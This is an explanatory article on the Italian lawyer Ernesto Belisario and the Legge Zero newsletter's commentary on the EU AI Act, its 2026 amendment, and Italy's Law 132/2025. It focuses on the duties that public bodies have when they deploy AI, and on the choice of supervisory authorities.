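# Ernesto Belisario on the EU AI Act and AI in Italian public administration

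## Who is Ernesto Belisario, and which rules does he comment on?

Ernesto Belisario is an Italian lawyer who specialises in the law of digital public administration, which covers how ministries, regions and municipalities keep electronic records, publish data, protect personal information and use computers to help make decisions. He is a co-founder and partner of the law firm E-Lex. He also writes Legge Zero, a weekly Italian-language newsletter on artificial intelligence, rules and rights, with seven colleagues. His comments on AI mainly concern the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and Law 132/2025, Italy's national law on the same subject.

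### From open data to AI

Belisario graduated in law from LUISS university in Rome in 2000. In 2003 he joined the bar in the southern city of Potenza, in July, and completed a postgraduate diploma in administrative law in Naples. Administrative law, which governs how public bodies act and how citizens can challenge them, has remained central to his practice. According to his *Curriculum vitae*, signed in September 2020, he ran his own office until September 2013 and moved to E-Lex the following month. One of his earliest publications is an essay on the electronic register in which public offices log their correspondence. In its title, he asks whether the register merely automates a paper book or is a first step towards a fully electronic administrative procedure. Much of his later work deals with similar questions about what happens to a legal procedure when software carries out part of it.

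In the 2010s his main subject was open data, which public bodies release in a form and under a licence that let anyone reuse it. He coordinated the group that wrote the Italian Open Data Licence and was in the group that drafted the government's open data handbook of October 2011. According to Personal Democracy's *Ernesto Belisario*, he was also lead researcher for Italy on the 2013 Open Data Barometer, a Web Foundation survey. In June 2016 he joined the Italian team for the Open Government Partnership, an international alliance of governments and civil society groups, and from May 2017 to June 2018 he advised the minister for simplification and public administration.

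Belisario's books cover digital public administration in general (*La nuova PA digitale*, 2009), the websites of public bodies (*I siti web delle PA*, 2010, edited with two others) and the release of public data (*Come si fa open data*, 2011). In 2018 he edited a commentary on the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, with the lawyers Giovanni Maria Riccio and Guido Scorza. The firm's older name, E-Lex Belisario Scorza Riccio & Partners, included all three surnames.

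AI enters his signed legal writing through administrative law. In December 2023 he and Francesca Ricciulli, a lawyer and researcher who also writes for Legge Zero, contributed a chapter on "algorithmic legality" to Raimondo, De Giovanni and Cal's *Intelligenza artificiale per la pubblica amministrazione* (2023). The chapter covers the conditions under which an administrative decision that an algorithm has helped to produce is lawful, and the procedural defects that can undermine it. It takes up principles that Italian courts had worked out before any AI statute existed:

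- Knowability: the person affected must be able to find out that the office used an algorithm and how it works.
- Non-exclusivity: a human official must be able to check the result and depart from it.
- Non-discrimination: the office must guard against unfair bias in the data and the method.

The chapter also has a section on the protection of personal data. An Italian municipality that used an algorithm in 2023 was therefore already subject to legal constraints, which Belisario had written about before the AI Act became law.

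Belisario has largely kept the roles listed in his CV. *Ernesto Belisario*, a speaker's biography for conference sessions between 2023 and 2025, lists him as senior partner of E-Lex and general secretary of the Istituto per le politiche dell'innovazione (Institute for Innovation Policy), which he helped to found. It also says that he teaches privacy and digital transformation law and serves as data protection officer, the person who oversees an organisation's compliance with the GDPR, for companies and public bodies. In November 2026 he took part in a debate in Rome on how AI changes online visibility, and Radio Radicale's *Da SEO a GEO* (2026) lists him as a lawyer and co-founder of E-Lex.

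### Legge Zero and the question of authorship

Legge Zero began in November 2023, within hours of the news that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The opening essay of the first issue, Legge Zero's *AI* (2023), says the project was started because even people who worked in the field could struggle to keep up. In a few weeks, the G7 countries had agreed a code of conduct for AI developers, governments had met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss AI safety, and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI. The essay also argues that ethical principles such as transparency and human control are important but no longer enough, and that legislators have to define what they mean in practice, which first requires understanding how the systems work, how companies train them and what controls exist.

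The early issues came out on Saturdays. By October 2025 the team counted "almost 100" Sunday newsletters, and issue 130 appeared just before the summer break of 2026. Subscription is free. A typical early issue had a main essay, a voice message of a couple of minutes from a guest, short news items, a court ruling or two, a cartoon, a book or podcast recommendation and a list of events. Some later issues are closer to a single long article. Issue 130, for instance, opens with a summary and then covers one subject, the labelling of AI-generated content. It starts with a fake photograph of the singer Katy Perry, then discusses the text of the AI Act and experiments on whether labels work.

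Eight people write the newsletter *Legge Zero*, according to its entry in the Reletter newsletter directory, which reproduces their short biographies. They are Belisario, Stelio Pagnotta, Giovanni Maria Riccio, Francesca Ricciulli, Alessandro Greco, Adriana Peduto, Alessia Greco and Stefano Manca. Most are lawyers, and Belisario, Riccio and Peduto are partners in E-Lex. Pagnotta works in public communication. Belisario's biography describes him as a senior partner on his business card, a "(young) lawyer" in his mind and a nerd at heart.

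The newsletter has eight writers, so an opinion in it is not necessarily Belisario's. Its usual voice is "we", though the first issue switches between "we" and "I". The main essay of issue 3, Legge Zero's *AI Act*, which came out in December 2023 just after the EU institutions had agreed on the law, uses "I" throughout without identifying the speaker. The writer has watched a conflict between business freedom and rights in the privacy field for more than twenty years, which would suit Belisario, who had then been at the bar for twenty. It would also suit others, such as Riccio, who dates his interest in law and technology to "the last millennium", and Peduto, who calls herself a lawyer of the analogue era. The essay refers to Riccio in the third person, but this doesn't rule him out, because the same issue also refers to Belisario that way, as a contributor to a podcast by the broadcaster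 RAI. Belisario is a plausible author of the essay, but it is safest to attribute its judgements to Legge Zero.

In issue 130 of Legge Zero, *Quanto sei trasparente?*, the writers disclose that they use generative AI to look for news and papers, compare sources, translate documents, make images, test arguments and correct drafts. Editorial meetings, checking and long writing sessions remain human work. The writers add that the names at the top of each issue mean that people, not a chatbot, answer for any mistake or unconvincing argument. The names do not certify that no AI took part. Belisario shares that responsibility, but a joint byline doesn't show who drafted a sentence or whether all the signatories hold a view with equal conviction.

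Belisario's signed chapters, interviews and recordings are firm evidence of his own views. Legge Zero's *L'AI Act è stato pubblicato* (2024), the issue on the AI Act's publication, includes a voice message in which he explains why the law concerns everyone, although the text introduces it with "we answer". Issue 130 points readers to his video conversation with Massimo Fellini for StartupItalia about "shadow AI", the use of AI tools by staff who do not tell their employer.

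### Clients and courses

Belisario earns his living from the subject he comments on. His client list for the eight years up to 2020 starts with AgID, the Agency for Digital Italy, which now has a formal role under the AI Act. It also includes the regions of Lombardy, Tuscany and Piedmont, the city of Cagliari, the ministry of culture and Sogei, the state-owned company that runs much of the tax administration's computing. The list is six years old, so it doesn't show whether AgID is still a client. E-Lex's *Lo studio*, an older description of the firm's services, lists legal training, support in relations with institutions and lobbying alongside ordinary legal advice.

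The team also uses the newsletter to sell courses. On 9 October 2025, the day before Law 132/2025 came into force, it advertised a webinar on complying with the law, taught by lawyers from E-Lex and aimed at, among others, public managers who needed to understand their obligations immediately. The same announcement, Legge Zero's *Gli eventi d'autunno di LeggeZero* (2025), offered the second edition of a course for public-sector chief AI officers, who direct an organisation's use of AI. The course covered technology, law and organisation in six sessions totalling 24 hours. Both the webinar and the course required payment.

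None of this makes his legal analysis wrong, and it is hardly unusual for an Italian lawyer in his field. But when a lawyer in this position argues that public offices need training, internal rules and expert guidance before they adopt AI, he is partly recommending services that his own firm sells, so the argument needs independent support. The team's recommendations don't always match what E-Lex sells. In issue 130 the team calls for a "gigantic" AI literacy effort for the general public, meaning one that teaches the skills and knowledge people need to use AI with an understanding of its limits and risks, and complains about the lack of television spots.

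The same work gives him a close view of how offices cope with new rules, which few commentators on the AI Act have. From 2011 until at least 2020, when he signed his CV, he was one of the experts of ANCI Risponde, a service that answers legal questions from municipalities.

### The AI Act: risks and roles

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Parliament and Council, the two bodies that pass EU laws, reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023 after a three-day session, according to the Camera dei deputati's *Il regolamento UE in materia di intelligenza artificiale*. The final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, with 180 recitals (introductory paragraphs explaining the rules' purpose), 113 articles and 13 annexes. As a regulation, it applies in every member state without a national law to adopt it. Its duties take effect in stages over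 several years.

The Act sets duties according to risk. Summaries usually divide AI systems into four classes, as Legge Zero did in issue 3:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans these uses. Legge Zero's examples were social scoring and predictive policing. The final text is narrower on policing: it bans predictions that a person will commit a crime if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits.
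- **High risk.** The Act allows these systems only under strict conditions, such as technical documentation, risk management, records that make results traceable, and human oversight. Examples are systems that help judges to apply the law, rank job applicants or decide who qualifies for public benefits.
- **Specific transparency risk.** People must be able to know that they are dealing with a chatbot, or that an image or recording is artificial.
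- **Minimal or no risk.** The Act adds hardly any duties.

For a public office, the risk class depends mostly on how it uses the system. A language model is a minor matter when an official uses it to tidy up meeting minutes, but the same model may become part of a high-risk system when the office uses it to rank job candidates. Separate rules cover companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

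Duties also depend on role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or organisation, public or private, that uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. If a municipality buys a chatbot from a software company to answer residents' questions about waste collection, the company is the provider, the municipality is the deployer, and the residents are neither. If the municipality instead commissions a chatbot and launches it under its own name, it can also become a provider.

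Article 50 of the Act divides transparency duties between providers and deployers. The provider must design a chatbot so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, and must add machine-readable marks to synthetic text, images, audio and video. The deployer must disclose deepfakes and tell people when it uses a system on them that recognises emotions or sorts them by biometric features. It must also label AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of general interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, except for the marking of synthetic content, which will apply from 2 December, as Legge Zero explained in issue 130.

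The newsletter's December 2023 summary of the political agreement mentioned obligations only for "providers and developers", but warned that the text was not yet available and that legal analysis was premature. The final law also put duties on deployers. These duties matter most to Belisario's usual audience, since most public offices buy their AI rather than build it.

### Law 132/2025 and the two agencies

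Law 132/2025 is dated 23 September 2025 and came into force on 10 October. It adds national principles and rules for particular fields, including health care, work, the professions, the courts and public administration. It does not replace the AI Act, and its opening provisions require courts and offices to interpret it in line with the European regulation. Parts of it depend on later implementing decrees and regulations that the government and other authorities must adopt.

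The law also settled who would supervise AI in Italy, which was undecided when the newsletter started. In 2023, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, had proposed that national data protection authorities do the job. Legge Zero called the proposal understandable but unlikely to succeed, and a few weeks later urged Italy to choose its authority quickly. Italy took almost two years to choose, and gave the main roles to two government agencies.

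AgID, which guides the digitalisation of public bodies and published a white paper on AI in public services in 2018, is the notifying authority. An independent body must check some high-risk systems before they go on sale. AgID assesses the bodies that want to do these checks, notifies the Commission of those it approves and monitors their work. ACN, the National Cybersecurity Agency, is the market surveillance authority. It supervises systems already on the market or in use, and it can inspect and impose penalties. If an AI system bought by a town hall broke the rules, for example, the inspectors would normally come from ACN. The financial regulators keep this task for banks, insurers and financial markets.

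## What does he say about the EU AI Act and the duties it puts on public bodies?

Most of Belisario's commentary on the AI Act is joint work with the other writers of Legge Zero. The clearest exception is his July 2024 audio message on why the Act concerns everyone, but Legge Zero has not published a transcript. He seems not to have written a signed article that goes through the Act's duties one by one. The detailed arguments are in a December 2023 essay, a March 2024 guide and the summer 2026 issue on transparency, and they count as the newsletter's views.

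### Why Legge Zero wanted a law

Legge Zero welcomed the EU institutions' political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, partly because legislators had dealt with online platforms late, perhaps too late to prevent harm to minors and, through disinformation, to democracy. AI developers had so far worked under few legal constraints, mainly the GDPR. Legge Zero argued that general ethical principles and codes of conduct could no longer reconcile such fast-moving technology with people's rights.

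The essay also links the Act's authority to how the institutions drafted it, through hearings, consultations and negotiations that involved interested parties from all 27 member states. The writer concedes that being first is not a value in itself, but says such a broad process would make the Act a point of reference for legislators elsewhere and for the companies and administrations that had to apply it.

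This part of the case is weaker. An open process can make a law more legitimate, but it is not evidence that the rules work. The final deal also came out of a trilogue, a closed-door negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission, so people who took part in the consultations could not know how much of their input would survive. According to the essay, several governments, including Italy's, pushed late for significant changes to the Parliament's version.

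Belisario also worried that the rules might be obsolete before they were fully in force, because AI was developing so quickly and the law would become applicable only after a two-year transition. But organisations needed time to comply without excessive cost. The Commission's partial remedy was the AI Pact, under which companies could volunteer to meet the main obligations early. Belisario took seriously the criticism that the Act might overburden small and medium-sized firms, and thought legislators might have to correct it after an initial period. Finally, he argued that Europe should not settle for being the guardian of freedoms while the United States and China dominated innovation, but he did not explain how the Act would help it avoid this.

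### Was the law obsolete before it applied?

The wait has been longer than feared in the essay, but mostly for a different reason. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties for high-risk systems had been due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, "at the very last minute", as the law firm Garrigues wrote in *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

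The legislators explained that the technical standards that help providers comply were late, as were the national authorities. Legge Zero had expressed concern that the technology would move too fast, but the immediate problem was delay by standards bodies and governments. In December 2023, the essay estimated that the law would apply in about two and a half years. For most high-risk uses in public offices, the wait will be four years.

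There is also some evidence that parts of the Act's text had become outdated. The amendment adds a ban on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, subject to conditions on what the provider or deployer intended or failed to prevent. The legislators cited technological and social developments since the Act's adoption, including the widespread use of such tools. But one missing prohibition does not make the whole law obsolete, and the EU added it within about two years. The high-risk categories should become outdated more slowly, because they describe what an office does with a system, such as deciding who gets a benefit, rather than a particular technology.

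The worry about small firms has more support, because the European Union acknowledged in the amendment that the compliance burden was heavier than expected. All small and medium-sized providers of high-risk systems can now set up the required quality management system in a simplified way, which previously only microenterprises could do. Small municipalities get less help. The Commission must pay particular attention to local public authorities when it writes guidelines, and the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, must prepare a questionnaire to help with fundamental rights impact assessments.

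After the amendment, the main dates are these:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most bans on unacceptable uses; the AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties under Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | The new ban on intimate and child abuse images; marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market before 2 August |
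| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The last date matters a lot to Belisario's audience. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start generally stays outside them until someone significantly changes its design. But if the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. On this point the Act is stricter with public bodies than with companies, though the deadline is generous. The grace period also covers later copies of the same model, so a municipality that buys a copy in 2029 can still benefit if the supplier first sold that model before December 2027 and has not significantly changed it.

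Issue 130 of Legge Zero came out just when the high-risk duties were originally due to begin, but it covers transparency and does not discuss the postponement. Belisario does not appear to have published a signed comment on it either.

### What a public deployer has to do

In March 2024, on the day the European Parliament approved the Act, Legge Zero published a special issue with ten questions and answers about it. The issue listed the main duties of deployers of high-risk systems, which are to use the systems properly, assign competent people to oversee them, monitor how they work, cooperate with the authorities and, in some cases, carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

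All five are in the final text, which adds practical detail. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, proper use means following the provider's instructions. The people who oversee the system need training and authority as well as competence, so a clerk who cannot challenge a result would not be suitable. If a deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

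The guide introduced its list with "among other things", and it left out several important duties. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control those logs. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes, or helps make, decisions about them.

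Article 49 also generally requires public authorities to register their use of an Annex III system in an EU database. If the system itself is missing from the database, they may not use it and must inform the provider or distributor. An office could usefully make this quick check before signing a contract.

The guide counts three risk classes (unacceptable, high, and low or minimal), while the December 2023 essay had four. The two differ mostly in presentation, since the Act does not number its classes. The guide treats transparency separately, which is useful because a high-risk system can also have transparency duties. But it wrongly extends those duties to "all AI models". Article 50 covers only particular systems and uses, such as chatbots and deepfakes.

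The guide is inconsistent about the fundamental rights impact assessment. Its description of the high-risk class implies that every such system needs one, but its list of deployers' duties correctly limits the requirement to the cases in Article 27. The European Commission's *Article 27* shows that the duty falls on public bodies and on private entities that provide public services, for the uses in Annex III other than critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 96* mentions education, health care, social services and housing as areas where private entities may provide such services. The duty also falls on deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance. A municipality that uses AI to rank job applicants must therefore carry out the assessment, but an ordinary company need not.

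The guide also misstates the maximum fine for supplying incorrect information as €7.5 million or 1.5% of worldwide annual turnover. The percentage in the final Act is 1%, according to the penalty provisions reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. The guide's other figures are correct: up to €35 million or 7% for prohibited uses, and up to €15 million or 3% for breaches of most other duties. The 3% tier covers a deployer's breach of Article 26 or Article 50. It does not cover Article 27, so the penalty for skipping the impact assessment depends more on national rules.

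These maximums don't show what a town hall would pay. Article 99(8), in the text reproduced by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX, lets each member state decide to what extent its public authorities can receive administrative fines. The guide does not mention this, and neither does issue 130 when it cites the €15 million ceiling. An Italian public manager therefore also has to check national law to estimate the financial risk.

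### An illustration: a municipal rent subsidy

Suppose a municipality buys an AI system that reads rent subsidy applications, scores each one and recommends whether to approve it. An official signs the final decision. The rules applied to this hypothetical case are those of the amended Act.

The municipality first has to classify the system. Annex III, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public assistance benefits. A subsidy that helps poor tenants keep their homes would probably qualify. The official's signature does not by itself remove the system from this category, because evaluating eligibility is enough. The European Commission's *Essential Services* explains that such systems can significantly affect people's livelihoods and fundamental rights.

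A more limited tool could fall outside the category. The European Commission's examples include a system that only indicates which office or person should assess an application, and one that uses anonymised data to suggest suitable services and pre-fill forms. The boundary may still change, since McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* describes the Commission's guidelines on this part of Annex III as a draft.

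If the system is high-risk, the municipality checks the EU database, registers its use and carries out the fundamental rights impact assessment before using the system for the first time. The assessment has to cover:

- the procedure in which staff will use the system, here the annual call for subsidies
- how long and how often they will use it
- the groups it is likely to affect, such as low-income tenants and their families
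- the specific risks of harm, for example low scores for people with irregular earnings
- how officials will oversee it
- what the municipality will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The municipality then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, which in Italy would normally be ACN. Since the 2026 amendment, a municipality that has already carried out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR can refer to the relevant parts of it or copy them into the new assessment. But a privacy assessment may contain little about discrimination or access to housing, and the municipality still has to cover those.

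Once the system is running, the municipality tells applicants that it uses AI, monitors the results and keeps the logs. The responsible official must be able to reject a recommendation. An applicant who is turned down can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role, a right that Legge Zero's March 2024 guide also mentions.

If the supplier launches the system after 2 December 2027, these duties apply from the first day. If the same model was on the market before then and its design stays essentially the same, the municipality may have until August 2030. In the meantime, it must still comply with the GDPR and with the principles that Italian courts developed and Belisario discussed in 2023, including the requirement that an official be able to check an algorithm's result and depart from it.

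### Do labels inform people?

Issue 33 of Legge Zero opened with the American law professor Lawrence Lessig's remark that the only true measure of a law's effectiveness is what happens when you repeal it. Since nobody could realistically repeal the AI Act to test it, Legge Zero concluded that people would have to find other measures. Two years later, issue 130 looked at experiments on AI labels to judge whether the transparency duties of Article 50 were likely to work.

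Practical guidance came only shortly before the duties took effect in August 2026. The Commission published its guidelines on 20 July, a few weeks after a voluntary code of practice came out. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the eve of the deadline. Legge Zero explains that users must know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with a chatbot, and must be able to notice a deepfake label without special tools. It cites a 2025 Guess advertisement in *Vogue* whose label would fail because it disclosed the AI-made image in a tiny line at the edge of the page.

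The issue is less exact about the machine-readable marks that providers must add to synthetic content. It gives 2 December 2026 as the starting date, but the European Union's amendment extended the deadline to that date only for systems already on the market before 2 August.

The experiments Legge Zero describes give only modest support for labelling AI content. In two of them, with 7,579 participants in total, labels made claims illustrated with misleading AI images somewhat less credible, but had no statistically significant effect on people's stated willingness to share, like or comment. In another study, 1,601 people read the same message on a matter of public interest, attributed to a human expert, to an "expert" AI or to nobody. The attribution made no significant difference to how persuasive or accurate they found it.

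In a study of more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU, labels on synthetic images lowered trust in false news, but they could also lower trust in true claims illustrated with such images. They could also make false claims with unlabelled images more believable. The researchers call this "implied authenticity", because if some fakes carry a warning, people may take the absence of one as a sign that something is genuine. Legge Zero notes that unlabelled fakes will continue to circulate, including older images and content from outside the EU. It also cites thirteen experiments in which people and organisations that disclosed their use of AI seemed less trustworthy, so honest users may be at a disadvantage to those who hide it.

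Legge Zero therefore warns that people may soon ignore AI labels, much as they close cookie banners without reading them. It still supports labelling, but wants labels to distinguish a cloned voice from a recording with the background noise removed. When it matters, labels should also tell people who published something, where they can verify its origin and whom they can challenge. Legge Zero also hopes that digital watermarks behind the visible label will make content traceable.

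The evidence justifies doubting that labels protect against disinformation, but it is less informative about public offices. None of these experiments tested whether residents who know that a municipal chatbot is a machine will double-check its answer or ask for an official. The study with identical messages can also be read harmlessly, since readers had little reason to find one version less accurate when the text was the same.

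Written notices may carry no label, because of the exception for text under human review and editorial responsibility. If a municipality uses AI to draft a school enrolment notice, residents then have to rely on the reviewing official to catch a wrong date or a missing condition.

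## What does he say about Italy's national AI law?

Belisario's own published comments on Law 132/2025 are brief. *Entra in vigore la legge 132/2025* (Sandonnini, 2025) quoted him in a round-up of reactions on the trade site AI4Business the day the law came into force. He supported the law's disclosure duties in principle, but doubted that the people bound by them understood AI well enough for their compliance to be more than a formality. The longer commentary is in Legge Zero, whose writers followed the bill from the government's first draft.

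He had also spoken at a Senate hearing on 22 April 2024, but it concerned a different AI bill, no. 1066, so it is not evidence of his view of the government's text.

### From draft to law

The Council of Ministers, Italy's cabinet, approved the draft AI law in April 2024. *Il DDL del Governo su IA, spiegato bene*, issue 22 of Legge Zero, supported the decision to send Parliament an ordinary bill instead of issuing an emergency decree, and expressed hope for as wide a debate as possible. The Senate passed the bill in March 2025. The Chamber of Deputies then changed it (Senato della Repubblica, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025), so it had to return to the Senate for a third reading.

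| Date | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | The cabinet approves a draft of 26 articles | – |
| 20 March 2025 | The Senate passes a version with 28 articles | 85 to 42 |
| 25 June 2025 | The Chamber passes an amended text | 136 to 94, 5 abstentions |
| 17 September 2025 | The Senate gives final approval | 77 to 55, 2 abstentions |

The first six articles set out general principles, and the next twelve set rules for particular fields. The rest cover the national AI strategy, the supervisory authorities, support for companies, copyright, criminal law and finance. Under one new offence, people who cause harm by spreading deepfakes face one to five years in prison.

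The Senate made one change that Legge Zero had suggested in issue 22, replacing the bill's own definitions with references to those in the AI Act. The European Commission had also asked for closer coordination, so the change can't be credited to the newsletter. *Cosa prevede il disegno di legge sull'IA approvato dal Senato* (2025), Legge Zero's issue 66, identifies a remaining contradiction in the bill. Article 3 ruled out any obligations beyond those in the AI Act, but another article let the government regulate the data, algorithms and mathematical methods used to train AI, which could create new obligations.

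The writers were less impressed by the general principles. Issue 80 of Legge Zero, *Ecco cosa conterrà la legge italiana sull'IA* (2025), called the Chamber's new protection of democratic debate from unlawful interference "more than agreeable", but found more risks in it than solutions. Issue 22 had quoted a rule from the government's draft requiring parental consent for children under 14 to use AI, more than a year before issue 80 presented it as an addition by the Chamber.

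### Servers in Italy

The Senate's version of Article 6 required public-sector AI systems to run on servers in Italy, except for military operations abroad. In March 2025, the newsletter Legge Zero objected that the rule was in an article on national security and defence but seemed to apply much more widely, so public offices might not know what they could buy. It also cited a report in the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore that large technology companies were alarmed.

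The Chamber deleted the rule, and in issue 80 Legge Zero welcomed the change as more flexible and better suited to the global cloud market. A municipality, for instance, would no longer have to reject a chatbot because it was hosted in Germany.

The final law still favours Italian data centres. Article 5 requires the state to steer public purchasing platforms towards suppliers that keep and process strategic data in Italy, within the limits of competition law. This is much milder than the deleted rule, but it can still affect which supplier wins a contract. Issue 80 does not mention it, although the EU law scholar Burelli (2025) explains that an earlier version was one of two provisions at the centre of the Commission's November 2024 opinion on the bill.

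### A law without new money

Article 27 bars the law from adding to public spending, except under Article 21, which funds a small AI trial at the foreign ministry. Administrations have to apply the law with the staff, equipment and money they already have. Issue 22 of Legge Zero linked this formula to twenty years of "zero-cost reforms" that were never put into practice, starting with Italy's Digital Administration Code. Belisario also called the law "zero cost" in October 2025, so the criticism is his as well as the newsletter's.

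Parliament attached no money to the law's new tasks. The €1 billion in the headline of one press report on the final vote, *Intelligenza artificiale, sì alla legge. C'è un miliardo*, is for investments in companies, so a town hall can't use it to train the official who has to check an AI system's recommendations. Legge Zero acknowledged the billion in issue 66 and asked how authorities and administrations would manage without resources of their own. Public offices could still pay for AI projects from other budgets, such as EU recovery funds.

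The newsletter's comparison with France is weaker. Issue 80 contrasts Italy with countries that "allocate" huge sums, citing France's €109 billion. President Macron announced that figure around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, and most of it was private and foreign investment, including tens of billions of euros from the United Arab Emirates for data centres. The French state's own share is harder to establish. The figure therefore doesn't show that French public offices received money that Italian ones were denied.

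Issue 22 expressed the hope that the era of unpaid expert committees was over. In June 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the 13 members of the committee preparing Italy's next AI strategy would work without pay until 31 January 2027. Several aims of the previous strategy, written in early 2024, had still not been carried out by June 2026.

### Who should supervise AI?

The dispute over AgID and ACN began before there was a bill. Around Easter 2024, Alessio Butti, the under-secretary for innovation, said in an interview that the government would choose the two agencies. Three civil society groups replied that both lacked independence from the government and called for a new independent authority. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, wrote to the government and Parliament to put itself forward.

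Issue 18 of Legge Zero, *IA*, has an unsigned first-person essay on the choice of authority. The writer doesn't pick a candidate, but argues that any authority would need to be independent, especially when the government itself uses AI. It would also need to coordinate with existing regulators and have staff with technical, ethical, legal and economic skills. A year later, in issue 66, the writers noted that the Senate had kept AgID and ACN despite objections from the Commission, the opposition and civil society, and referred readers to issue 49 for the dispute.

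The Commission's objection is the hardest to dismiss. According to the digital rights group Hermes Center (2025), the Commission reminded Italy that its AI authorities had to meet the independence standard in Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice. The AI Act refers to that standard for supervising certain sensitive uses, including policing, border control and the courts. ACN answers to the prime minister, so if it has to inspect a police system, one part of the government is checking another.

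The government had a practical reason to use existing agencies, since the AI Act required member states to name their authorities by August 2025 and a new body would have needed time and money. Its June 2026 press release presenting the follow-up decrees, reproduced by Certifico, listed "coordinated authorities" among its aims. Speed and coordination are advantages, but they don't resolve the objection about independence. Belisario, who has had AgID as a client, does not appear to have said under his own name which authority he would have preferred.

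Issue 80 of Legge Zero also warned that a provider or user might have to deal with four authorities over a single AI project, which would not simplify matters. AgID and ACN have their new roles, while the Garante and AGCOM, the communications regulator, keep their existing powers.

A public office could have to deal with all four authorities, but most should expect fewer. In the earlier example of a municipality that buys a tool to assess rent subsidies, ACN would supervise the AI system and the Garante would supervise the handling of personal data. AgID's role under the AI Act mainly concerns the bodies that certify systems, and AGCOM would have little reason to get involved. A single new AI authority would still have overlapped with the Garante. Legge Zero accepted in issue 22 that the Garante's powers had to stay intact.

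### How many decrees, and where are they?

Issue 22 counted seven regulations and decrees that the government's draft left for later. The newsletter counted "at least six" for the Senate and Chamber texts, and Belisario spoke of twelve in October 2025.

These numbers can all be right. The newsletter gave a minimum and counted only regulations and decrees. Belisario counted "decrees and implementing measures", a wider group that could include, for example, the health data guidelines that the Senate text assigned to the national health agency. This explanation is likely but not certain, because neither he nor the newsletter listed the items. The total can also change, because the government can adopt several decrees under one delegation from Parliament.

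Legge Zero warned that institutions and companies would wait for the details before acting. Its main precedent was AgID's blockchain guidelines, which were due in 2018 and never appeared. It argued that Parliament should pass only the essential rules and leave the rest to soft law, meaning guidance that authorities can update without new legislation. But the blockchain guidelines were themselves soft law, so the example doesn't show that soft law arrives any faster. Issue 80 also warns against compliance systems that need hundreds of pages of guidelines, which soft law can easily produce.

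Some of the law's rules apply immediately, as Fotina pointed out in *AI, final go-ahead from the Senate*. The government had twelve months to issue the main decrees. On 10 June 2026, eight months into that period, the cabinet gave two drafts preliminary approval, according to the technology lawyer Ferrari (2026).

One draft covers police use of AI and criminal and civil liability. The government sent it to the Senate on 24 June (Senato della Repubblica, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale*, 2026). The other draft sets out the powers of the AI authorities and rules on training in schools, public administration, health care, work and the courts. In the letter accompanying this second draft, published by the Senato della Repubblica, the minister Luca Ciriani stressed that it needed to take effect as soon as possible. The Garante gave its opinion on 14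 July (Garante Privacy, *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna*, 2026).

At least one decree has followed. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm, Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026 allows people harmed by AI to claim directly against the insurer. It is unclear whether the government has also adopted the decree on the authorities' powers.

This record partly supports Legge Zero's warning. The delay didn't paralyse the whole law, but the draft on supervisory powers was still under examination in July 2026, less than three weeks before the AI Act's transparency duties began. In a note for a hearing that month, published by the Camera dei deputati (2026), the philosopher Teresa Numerico also complained about money, saying that doing all the planned work at practically no cost guaranteed failure. She objected too that the two agencies were not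 independent of the government. Belisario does not appear to have commented publicly on either draft or on Decree 160.

### Did Parliament take too long?

When issue 80 came out, the bill had been in progress for 14 months, 11 of them in the Senate. Legge Zero conceded that this was normal for Italy but called it far too slow for AI, citing ChatGPT's growth from 180 million monthly users in April 2024 to 800 million weekly users in June 2025.

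The first figure counts monthly users and the second counts weekly users. Anyone who uses ChatGPT in a given week is also a monthly user, so the monthly total can't be lower than the weekly one. If both numbers were right, the comparison would understate the growth, which would be at least 4.4-fold. But the second number looks too high for June, since OpenAI reported about 700 million weekly users in August and reached 800 million only in October. Use still grew very quickly. The newsletter's other statistic, a rise from 12 to 35 large language models, is of little use without an explanation of which models it includes.

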